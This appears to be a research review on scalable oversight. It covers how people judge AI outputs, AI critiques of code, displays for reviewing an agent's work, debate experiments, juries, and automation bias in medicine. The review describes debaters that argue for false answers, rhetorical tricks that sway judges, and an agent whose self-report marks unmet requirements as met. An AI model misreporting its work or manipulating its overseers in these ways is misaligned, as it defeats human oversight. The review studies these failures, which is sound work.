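Even at 91.3% accuracy, the verdicts on about 167 sentences are wrong. The AI fact-checker was confident about around three quarters of these, so no participant's rating could correct them. The confidence score measures how consistently the fact-checker reaches the same verdict across runs. If it makes the same mistake in every run, the score is 100% and no human reviews the mistake.

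### Why a verdict is easier to accept than to check

Earlier research had cast doubt on the idea that explanations help people spot an AI's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as their participants, so that deferring to it would not be the best strategy. On three tasks, the AI's advice improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

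Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared explanations with evidence. Eighty people recruited online each judged 20 claims that other people had written from Wikipedia and made hard to check. Sixteen participants saw only the claims, and four other groups of sixteen each got a different kind of help. ChatGPT, which had access to the ten Wikipedia passages that some participants saw, judged 78% of the claims correctly.

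| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages plus verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people with the explanation scored 74% and people with the passages scored 73%. Both groups would have done better by always accepting ChatGPT's verdict. People took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw its explanation were much less accurate than people who saw only the claim.

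Adding the passages to the explanation did little to solve this problem, even though people read them. When ChatGPT was wrong, participants who saw both the passages and the explanation scored 43%, not significantly better than those who saw only the explanation. Jain and colleagues' raters also saw quotations when they accepted wrong verdicts. In both studies, people were misled less often when they saw the evidence without a verdict.

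Participants who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. One true claim was that Charles Evans Hughes, an American judge, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then explained that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A more capable AI would contradict itself less often, so judges need another way to catch its mistakes.

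Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, attribute over-reliance to the effort of checking. A person can work out the answer themselves, check the AI's explanation, or accept the AI's answer with almost no effort. If checking is about as much work as doing the task, an explanation gives people little reason to check. They point out that in a reading task from Bansal and colleagues' study, reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as answering the question.

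They tested this idea with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI named the correct exit 80% of the time, and some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. In the small and medium mazes, the highlighted route did not change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest maze, a 50-by-50 grid, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits. Checking whether the route crossed a wall took much less effort than solving a maze of that size.

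Further experiments supported the same account. Over-reliance fell more when the route was shown as a highlighted line than as a written list of turns, which is harder to check. It also fell when correct answers earned more money. Jain and colleagues' bonus did not reduce over-reliance. This may be because extra effort is sure to reveal a mistake in a maze but may not lead a fact-checker to the right source.

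A route through a maze is also an unusually good explanation, because an unbroken route proves that the exit is correct. Written reasons rarely prove an answer. Someone checking whether an AI has summarised its sources fairly must read the sources, which is most of the work of answering the question. They can skip that work if the screen shows a verdict, but otherwise they have to draw a conclusion from the evidence themselves. This would explain why quotations alone did no harm in Jain and colleagues' experiment, although they didn't measure how much effort each kind of help required.

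Showing the judge evidence also has a weakness, because the evidence must first be found. For about 18% of the claims in Si and colleagues' study, the ten passages lacked at least one sentence that readers needed to judge the claim, and people were less accurate on those claims. A search program found the passages, and an AI trained to look for material on both sides chose the quotations. Neither study tested an AI that chose true but misleading quotations to persuade.

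### When people know more than the AI

Jain and colleagues' method depends on finding cases where people are better than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues also found this condition important in their 2024 review. On average, people and AI together beat either alone by 0.46 on the review's standard scale when people were the more accurate of the two, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

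Vaccaro and colleagues compare two tasks from a study that used the same experimental design for several. On bird photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own opinion. The comparison can't prove this, because tasks that suit people could differ from the others in other ways.

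Scalable oversight assumes the less favourable case, in which the AI is better than people overall. Splitting the questions between people and the AI by confidence avoids part of the problem, because people get only the questions on which they have an advantage. Only three experiments in the 2024 review assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance.

A larger review has since covered generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, people or AI (by 0.35). The second result comes from the minority of experiments that also tested AI alone. Combinations that divided the work between people and AI did better on this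 second comparison than those that didn't.

The two reviews differ on explanations. In the 2024 review, neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. In the newer one, explanations were associated with larger gains from using AI, but the researchers reported this link only for gains over people working alone. This pattern would appear if explanations made people accept more advice from an AI that is usually right. Other features of the experiments could also have caused the link, since the review did not compare otherwise identical systems with and without explanations.

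### Lists of errors

A critique gives the judge something more specific to check than a general argument does. It points to a part of the answer and describes what is wrong with it, so the judge can examine that part without searching the whole answer.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tested whether AI-written critiques help people find faults in summaries of stories and articles. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. Reviewers had to list as many faults in the summary as they could, reading only as much of the original text as they needed. In half of the reviews, they also saw eight AI-written critiques, which they could use, edit or ignore.

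The AI wrote some of the summaries, people wrote others honestly, and people wrote the rest with a deliberate, subtle flaw. Reviewers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with AI critiques and 27% without them. The people who had planted the flaws also judged whether the reviewers' other criticisms were valid. They accepted 71% from aided reviewers and 73% from unaided ones, so the aided reviewers' longer lists weren't noticeably less reliable.

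Aided reviewers also became harsher. They found fault with 78% of the AI's own summaries, compared with 54% for unaided reviewers, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Saunders and colleagues did not measure the AI critic's performance alone, so the experiment cannot show whether the reviewers added anything.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) made that comparison for computer code. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to critique Python programs written by ChatGPT. One program was supposed to open only files in a folder called "/safedir". It checked only whether a file's location began with those characters, so it would also have opened files in a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT's critique identified this security hole but exaggerated the importance of other issues.

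The researchers paid contractors to plant difficult bugs in programs written by ChatGPT, so they would know what a reviewer should find. The contractors tested each bug on an AI critic and aimed for bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. The researchers also used natural bugs that a human reviewer had already caught, which were easier to find and usually less serious.

Other contractors then reviewed the code, some alone and some starting from CriticGPT's comments. Half of them reported at least five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors did alone. McAleese and colleagues thought this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews, and secondarily because they had gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries.

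The comparison with teams used the natural bugs. Contractors with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than contractors alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They removed some of its false alarms, so teams reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT, though still more than contractors alone. When contractors compared reviews without knowing who had written them, they preferred CriticGPT's to a human's 63% of the time and a team's to a human's 60% of the time. These figures provide no evidence that they considered teams better than CriticGPT alone.

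Invented bugs matter more as the code under review gets better. Suppose a critic notices 80% of serious bugs but also reports one in 30% of sound programs. If 50 of 100 programs have a serious bug, the critic flags 55 programs, and 40 of them are faulty. If only five of the 100 have one, it flags about 32, and only four of them are faulty. A judge who believed every critique would reject about 28 sound programs. These numbers are hypothetical, but any critic with a steady rate of false alarms has this problem.

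The same difficulty affects a promising result from ChatGPT's training data. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique and lowered the rating substantially 24% of the time. Second raters without critiques did so only 6% of the time. CriticGPT may have found real errors that the first rater missed. But the 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT flagged, and some reviewers may have accepted critiques that described nonexistent problems.

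Most of the study measured the quality of reviews, and the contractors who graded them had a description of the known bug. Without one, they often disagreed about which of two reviews was better. In a separate experiment, closer to a judge's decision, contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one of two solutions to a hard programming problem without running the code. One solution had passed its tests and the other had failed. Showing contractors critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve their choices.

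That experiment used an early critic, with one critique per solution. The researchers had also generated many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, so the critic may have had too little computing power for such difficult comparisons. Stronger critics could do better. But the result shows that a method can help people find more bugs in everyday code without helping them choose between two solutions that are hard to tell apart.

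### Reviewing an agent's work

When an AI agent does a task on a computer, the judge may also see a record of how the agent did it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* examined such records in three small studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent searched the web, clicked through sites and filled in forms. The usual display listed the agent's plan and actions, with summaries and screenshots.

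In the first study, participants used the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

The second study tried three shorter displays of finished tasks. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary that linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the difference. But participants often said they accepted a wrong answer because the process looked sensible, even though an agent can make mistakes while following a sound plan. One wrote that "the steps it followed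 from the plan seem logical".

In the final study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into the full record and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Participants judged eight finished tasks, four with this display and four with the usual one, at about five minutes each. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

| | Usual display | New display |
|---|---|---|
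| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers that participants accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time when they spotted an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts of accepted wrong answers are calculated from the averages in the paper. Accuracy rose slightly because participants rejected two correct answers with the usual display and none with the new one, not because they caught more errors. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real improvement, but when participants missed an error, the clearest effect of the new display was to make them more confident that the agent was right.

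The display may be part of the cause. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, which the researchers based on the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, participants saw a green tick.

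## Judges who read a debate between two AIs

When one AI explains its answer, the judge has to notice what the explanation leaves out, whereas in a debate a second AI gains by pointing out the omission. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two AIs each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which AI gave the most true and useful information, and that AI wins while the other loses. The proposal relies on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", in which case an AI that learns to win debates would also learn to tell the truth.

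One of their examples shows how a debate could check far more work than the judge could do alone. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but has no time to test them all, so Alice must say how many of the primes lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half the same way. After about 20 splits they disagree about one number, and the judge tests it. Bob can win whenever Alice's total is false, so her best strategy is to give the true one.

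Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters and an error-free judge, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks a single AI's answer without hearing an opponent can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify.

Human judges make errors, so Irving and colleagues called for experiments. A researcher can give one debater the true answer and the other a false one, then count how often judges choose the true answer. If an honest debater beat every possible liar, honesty would be the winning strategy with judges like these, but a study can only show that the honest debater beat the liars who took part. In the debates Irving and colleagues proposed, both AIs may give the same answer, and a debater resigns once it sees no way to change the judge's mind. Experiments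 instead force one debater to lie and usually stop after a fixed number of turns.

Irving and colleagues used a program as the judge in their own experiment. It had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When two debaters took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit named in advance, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. Part of that gain came from having only two digits to choose between. When the program chose among all ten, debate still raised its accuracy to 74.4%.

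### Stories that judges could open

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), freelance writers played the debaters. Each writer read one of the QuALITY stories and wrote a short argument for a right or a wrong answer, with up to three quotations. Writers earned a bonus when a judge believed them. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers.

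Judges did worst with only the story and best when they also had both sides' quotations. Adding the arguments gave no further benefit. In a later survey, people who said they had read the quotations had been more accurate than those who hadn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of rebuttals, because the writers in the earlier experiment had not answered each other. They also chose better judges, the top 16 of 32 people in a pilot, and gave them five minutes per judgment. When given the story and quotations, these judges answered 74.8% of questions correctly and 17.5% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. When also given the arguments and rebuttals, they answered 72.2% correctly and 20.7% wrongly, a difference that could be due to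 chance. The arguments also made no significant difference when the researchers changed the payments to encourage judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure.

These judges could open the story, so the debaters had only a small advantage over them. One debate also shows how hard it is to verify that something is absent from a story. The question was about an alien ship's main concern, and the wrong answer involved bounty hunters. The honest writer pointed out that the story never mentions any, which refutes the wrong answer. But no quotation can prove this, and a judge with five minutes can't read the whole story to confirm it.

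Two-sided written arguments brought no clear overall benefit in Recchia and colleagues' first study or in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment either.

### Stories that judges could not see

Michael and colleagues hid the story from judges, who saw only the passages that debaters quoted. When people argued, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after an assigned consultancy. When GPT-4 argued instead, judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after a consultancy. Debate's advantage therefore seems to have depended on skilled debaters.

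Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. Judges were right 74% of the time overall, so they must have been wrong only about 12% of the time when the consultant was honest. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* attributes many of these mistakes to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent can quote the passage that a dishonest debater left out.

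In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges answered questions about stories hidden from them. They were right 88% of the time after reading a debate between two AIs, 78% after questioning a consultant, and 60% with no help. Debate therefore closed at least 70% of the gap between judges with no help and people who had read the whole story.

A program checked that the debaters' quotations appeared in the story. Without that check, a liar could invent a passage, and the judge would have only the opponent's word that it was false. Khan and colleagues also found that AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. More persuasive debaters may partly explain why their AI debates worked and Michael and colleagues' did not.

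### Judges who start with a belief

Few people have an opinion about an obscure science-fiction story, but a supervisor may well have one about the answer to a real question. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what they already believe.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. They collected 448 sessions each of debate and consultancy. Judges averaged 8.8 debates or 6.6 consultancies each, which implies about 51 debate judges and 68 consultancy judges.

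Mainstream judges and sceptics both judged more accurately after debates between two AIs than after consultancies with one, but sceptics benefited less, even though they had more mistaken beliefs to correct. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0% with consultancy and 9.9% with debate. Sceptics changed their minds in much the same way under both methods.

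Carro and colleagues instead used little-known technologies about which most people would have weak beliefs, such as mirror molecules and exascale computers. Before judging the specific statements under debate, participants chose between two general statements, for example that people have developed supersonic aircraft or that they have not. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and had three turns of at most 100 words each.

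The debater with the false statement also had to stick to the false general view. In the debate about American policy on supersonic flight, one side cited Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. The other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Judges could not look anything up, but some would have heard of Concorde. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no subject specialist checked them.

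| What judges did | Judges | Right at first | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Questioned an assigned consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Read a debate, then talked to other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate, then talked to two AIs | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

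### Whether 57.6% is better than guessing

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). But those judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, and they ended with 53 right answers out of 92. Carro and colleagues do not report a test of this final score against chance. Their counts give a p-value of about 0.18 for that test, so guessing could plausibly have produced a score this high.

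The way judges changed their minds is better evidence for debate. After a debate, 19 of the 54 judges who started out wrong switched to the right answer, while only four of the 38 who started out right switched to the wrong one. If the debate had merely confused judges into guessing again, the two rates would have been similar. After consultancy they were almost equal, at 16 of 39 and 18 of 41.

The headline result leaves out some of the judges who read a debate. Judges who went on to a discussion had first read a debate and answered alone, just as the other 92 did. Accuracy across all three groups, 324 judges in total, rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. The final score is clearly above chance, with a p-value of about 0.002 if the judgments are independent. Debate helped these judges, but by ten points rather than the sixteen in the headline result.

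The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker. Carro and colleagues tested each method against its own starting point but did not report a direct comparison of the two for human judges. The final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% differ by about nine points, with a p-value of roughly 0.3, or about 0.1 when all 324 debate judges are included. A study would need about 500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of nine points.

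Debate's advantage is larger when measured by improvement, because the 92 debate judges gained 16 points while the consultancy judges lost two or three. But the debate judges started ten points lower, so they had more room to improve. The comparison also used assigned consultancy, which is an easy baseline to beat.

Among the 92 judges, those who began with the false general view improved from 20% to 44% accuracy on the specific question after debate, so most of them were still wrong. Those who began with the true general view improved from 62% to 70%. Consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 for debate, but did not make judges more accurate.

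Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people about a related question that the debate had not covered. They scored 58.4%, almost the same as judges who answered the debated question, and the researchers took this as a sign that the benefit carries over. But the true difference could be as large as 13 to 15 points either way, and 58.4% was not significantly above chance.

### Juries

Irving and colleagues suggested that a majority vote of several judges might be more reliable than one judge. Suppose that three people judge independently and each has a probability p of being right. The majority is then right with probability

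3p² − 2p³

If three judges vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 64.8% of the time, but this falls to 35.2% if each judge's chance is 40%. Voting therefore lowers accuracy on questions where most people share a bias, which are the questions a dishonest debater would look for.

Voudouris, Witte and colleagues analyze this danger theoretically in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues' summary, they show that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. They suggest that juries with varied members could reduce the risk, but warn that this wouldn't work if the members shared a bias. They also consider it crucial to test juries against the false claims a hostile debater would pick. Carro and colleagues assigned the claims in advance, so their experiment measures how juries do on average.

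Researchers formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. The majority in a group was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these scores to 45.8% and 65.3%. Most of the majority's improvement came from reading the debate. In a largely overlapping pool of judges, individuals were already right 61.3% of the time after reading, so a simple vote added about one percentage point.

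In one version of the discussion, two to four people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. In another, one person exchanged messages with two AIs that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy barely changed in the human groups, and the small rise in the groups with AIs could be due to chance. Confidence rose by about five points in both versions.

Confidence was more useful for deciding which judgments to keep. Of the judgments with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74% were right. Selecting judgments this way would stop working if debaters learned to make judges confident in wrong answers.

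### When the judge is an AI

Carro and colleagues ran the same debates with five leading AI models as judges. Before the debates, the models answered 84% to 93% of the questions correctly, probably because the facts were in their training data. Debate raised GPT-5.2's score from 85% to 90%, a significant improvement. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance, and the other three models' scores changed little.

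Small models did worse. The accuracy of Google's Gemma-3-4b fell from 72% to 48%. It was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27% when it came second, so its verdict depended heavily on the order of the arguments. The researchers averaged over both orders, which removes the bias from the comparison but doesn't make the judge better.

To imitate people with false beliefs, Carro and colleagues instructed some models to hold a given view and to revise it only for strong reasons. GPT-4o gained seven points from debate and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten, while three other leading models hardly changed. These results may partly reflect how each model balances two conflicting instructions, whereas a person with a false belief has not been instructed to keep it.

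Results from panels of AI judges support the warning about shared biases. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, their accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. When the seven judges were different models with different assigned personalities, it rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Making three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 agree on a single answer lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, because judges with the right answer often switched to the others' answer.

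### What the second AI adds

AI judges are cheap enough that researchers can vary the task and the rules of debate far more than they can with people. Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on nine tasks. On questions about a text the judges couldn't see, they did better after a debate than with no help, but better still when they could read the text themselves. On questions with nothing hidden, such as maths and logic problems, weaker judges did only slightly better with debate than alone, or no better.

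Debaters who can read a text hidden from the judge are sure to know something useful. Without such a text, they have to be better than the judge at the task itself for debate to help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports no benefit on code and logic tasks where the AI arguing about an answer was no better than the judge at telling whether it was right. The judge must also be able to follow the debate. According to Carro and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that debate works best when the gap between debaters and judge is neither very small nor very large. That would help explain Carro and colleagues' results for AI judges, but human judges fit the pattern less well, because they still benefited even though they were presumably furthest behind Claude Opus 4.5.

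Debate's advantage over consultancy also depends on who picks the consultant's side. When Kenton and colleagues let a consultant argue for its own choice, AI judges found it equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When a second AI opposed an AI arguing for its own choice, judges accepted right answers slightly less often than in the consultancy but were much better at rejecting wrong ones.

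Adding an opponent therefore raises the judge's average accuracy only if the first AI is wrong often enough. Suppose an opponent lowers the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points when the first AI is right and raises it by 20 points when the first AI is wrong. Debate then improves average accuracy only if the first AI is wrong more than one time in six. At lower error rates, debate may still be the better choice for safety, because the judge catches more of the wrong answers.

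Much of the benefit may come from hearing both sides, whether or not they respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports an AI judge's scores on questions about a text the judge couldn't see, with and without rebuttals.

| | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two consultants, no rebuttal | 82.2% | 62.0% |
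| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

On the easier questions, the second case accounts for nearly all of debate's nine-point lead over a single consultant. On the harder ones, rebuttal may add a few more points. The AI judge was equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates, so length alone probably doesn't explain why Parrish and colleagues' short debates failed where later ones succeeded. In their study, judges could open the story, and debate was compared with the story plus quotations, a much stronger baseline than a consultant who is wrong half the time.

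*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the contest with collaboration. Two AIs that disagree look together for the premise or step that causes their disagreement, and either may change its answer. On expert-level questions, weak AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. But once the two AIs agree, the judge almost always accepts their answer, so the judge's accuracy mainly reflects the AIs' ability. The method also assumes that both AIs are trying to find the truth, which oversight is supposed to check.

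### Debaters who exploit weaknesses in judgment

Debate can work even if lies are as convincing as the truth, as long as an opponent can expose them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which a single AI, with no opponent, argued for true or false claims. When people started with low confidence, the AI was as persuasive for falsehoods as for truths. Falsehoods did relatively worse only when people were already confident of the truth. Supervisors of a more capable AI will often be unsure of the answer, so they would depend on the opponent's refutation.

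*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric can sway judges in a debate. 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story, without reading the story itself. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had one side use a rhetorical trick: longer speeches, needless jargon, logical fallacies, or framing that kept returning to the first information judges had seen. These tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was right or wrong. No trick had a significant effect by itself.

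Liu and colleagues rewrote only the speeches of the side using the trick, so its opponent never pointed out the fallacy or the jargon. They had also tested the tricks on six AI models and kept only those that swayed at least one. The 8.6-point effect shows that judges can be manipulated, but it might be smaller if the opponent could respond. Judges who correctly identified the side using a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for judges who did not.

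Speaking order seemed to matter more than any trick. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side, which accused the real culprit, spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the difference could have arisen because the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first were easier. Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by presenting each debate in both orders, as did Carro and colleagues.

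Judges in Liu and colleagues' sample were right only about 52% of the time overall, assuming its two halves were about equal in size. Among the 242 who explained their verdict, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as motive or opportunity. Better judges may just be more likely to look at physical evidence, so Liu and colleagues suggest testing whether instructions to check the evidence behind each argument would help.

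## From lay participants to expert supervisors

Most judges in these experiments were lay participants, but the people who check the work of advanced AI systems will often be specialists. To apply the results to specialists, researchers need an argument like this:

1. What matters is the gap between the judge and the AI, not how much the judge knows.
2. Experts who face a large gap behave as lay people do when they face a smaller one.
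3. Results from lay participants therefore predict how well experts will supervise more capable systems.

Irving and Askell's comparison between a layperson and a future immunologist relies on something similar. The two premises are in tension. If only the gap mattered, experts would behave like lay people who face a gap of the same size, not a smaller one. But the second premise is that expertise makes up for part of the gap, which implies that the judge's own knowledge also matters.

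### Equal gaps can give different results

Suppose a lay judge who is right 55% of the time alone uses an AI that is right 75% of the time, and a specialist who is right 75% of the time alone uses an AI that is right 95% of the time. Both judges are 20 points behind their AI. If each accepts 90% of their AI's right answers and rejects 30% of its wrong ones, then on two-choice questions the lay judge scores 75%, the same as the AI, while the specialist scores 87%, eight points below it. The size of the gap can't predict the result by itself, even when two judges are equally discerning, because the result also depends on how often the AI is right.

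The closest thing to a real test is the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, because the sentences and the AI stayed the same while the people improved. With practice, unaided raters' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7% on all the sentences, and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 that the AI was least sure about. Search results and quotations had added six points to the earlier raters' accuracy on those 280 sentences, but they made no significant difference for the practised raters. When practised raters saw the AI's full output, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, their accuracy fell to 70.0%. The same output without the confidence scores had no significant effect.

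This result may reflect the gap between judge and AI as well as the judge's level, because both changed. The AI was right on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences, so the raters started seven points ahead of it and finished 14 points ahead. They therefore had more accuracy to lose by accepting its verdicts. Across all 1,918 sentences, where the AI still led by 87.7% to 82.7%, Jain and colleagues report that people with help did better than people without it, though not as well as the AI. Help was useful where the AI was ahead and sometimes harmful where it was behind, roughly as the first premise predicts.

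Practice was not randomly assigned, however.

The raters came from the same pool at a later date, some had practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks, and those who found the work hard may have left. The practised raters also weren't experts, since they had learned how to check a sentence but had no special knowledge of its subject.

### Professionals with right and wrong advice

Most of the evidence on trained professionals comes from medicine, where researchers have given doctors deliberately wrong advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the X-rays correctly. Their scores varied much more when the suggestions were wrong, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*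 (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, gave nine readers brain scans on which an AI had raised false alarms. Without the AI, each group of readers had rated 60% to 63% of these scans as unremarkable.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
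| Breast X-rays graded correctly after a wrong suggestion | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Brain scans rated unremarkable despite a false alarm | 23.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

More experienced readers were misled less often in both studies, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading breast X-ray cases wrong. The brain-scan result is uncertain because each percentage comes from only 30 ratings.

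*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger experiment, in which 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine reviewed the same eight chest X-rays. The internal and emergency physicians see such X-rays often but have less training in reading them. Each doctor got right advice on six cases and wrong advice on two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI.

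When the advice was wrong, 27.5% of radiologists and 41.7% of the other physicians misdiagnosed both cases, while 28.3% and 17.3% got both right. This implies that radiologists were right on about 50% of the cases with wrong advice and the other physicians on about 38%. Both groups scored roughly 40 percentage points higher when the advice was right. Radiologists did better than the other physicians with either kind of advice, but the quality of the advice affected their scores just as much. The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show how much of the 40-point difference arose because right advice helped and how much because wrong advice hurt.

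An AI can also mislead an expert by failing to flag a problem. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the median radiologist caught 71% of cancers, but only 39% of those the AI had missed. The radiologists also spent less time looking at the cancers the AI missed. An explanation of the AI's findings would not have helped in these cases, because the AI had not found the cancers.

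Most of these doctors could have done the task without help, so the studies provide little evidence about experts supervising AI that is far more capable than they are. They do show that experts still over-rely on AI even when the gap in ability is small. A trial that Sánchez reviews comes closer to testing a large gap. Physicians who worked through written cases with GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for physicians without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Using GPT-4 therefore closed two points of an 18-point gap. In Chang and colleagues' study, ordinary people who used GPT-4o on high school maths closed 29 points of a 44-point gap.

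That comparison counts against the second premise, but the tasks were very different. Open-ended diagnosis requires the user to decide what to ask and how to combine the replies. Members of the public who used AI models on medical questions also did no better than a control group, so the physicians' result may be due more to the task than to their expertise.

### Explanations for doctors

Few of these studies varied the explanation separately from the advice. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) did so in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. They gave 222 physicians correct advice, with or without a mark on the X-ray showing where the problem was. The mark improved the diagnoses of internal medicine and emergency physicians by 5.66%. The 3.41% improvement for radiologists could have been due to chance, and so could the difference between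 the two improvements.

On the hardest X-ray, however, the mark seemed to help radiologists much more than on the others. The second premise predicts this, since a radiologist with a hard enough case is in much the same position as an emergency physician with an ordinary one. But this result comes from a single X-ray, and because all the advice was correct, the experiment couldn't test whether marks help doctors reject incorrect advice.

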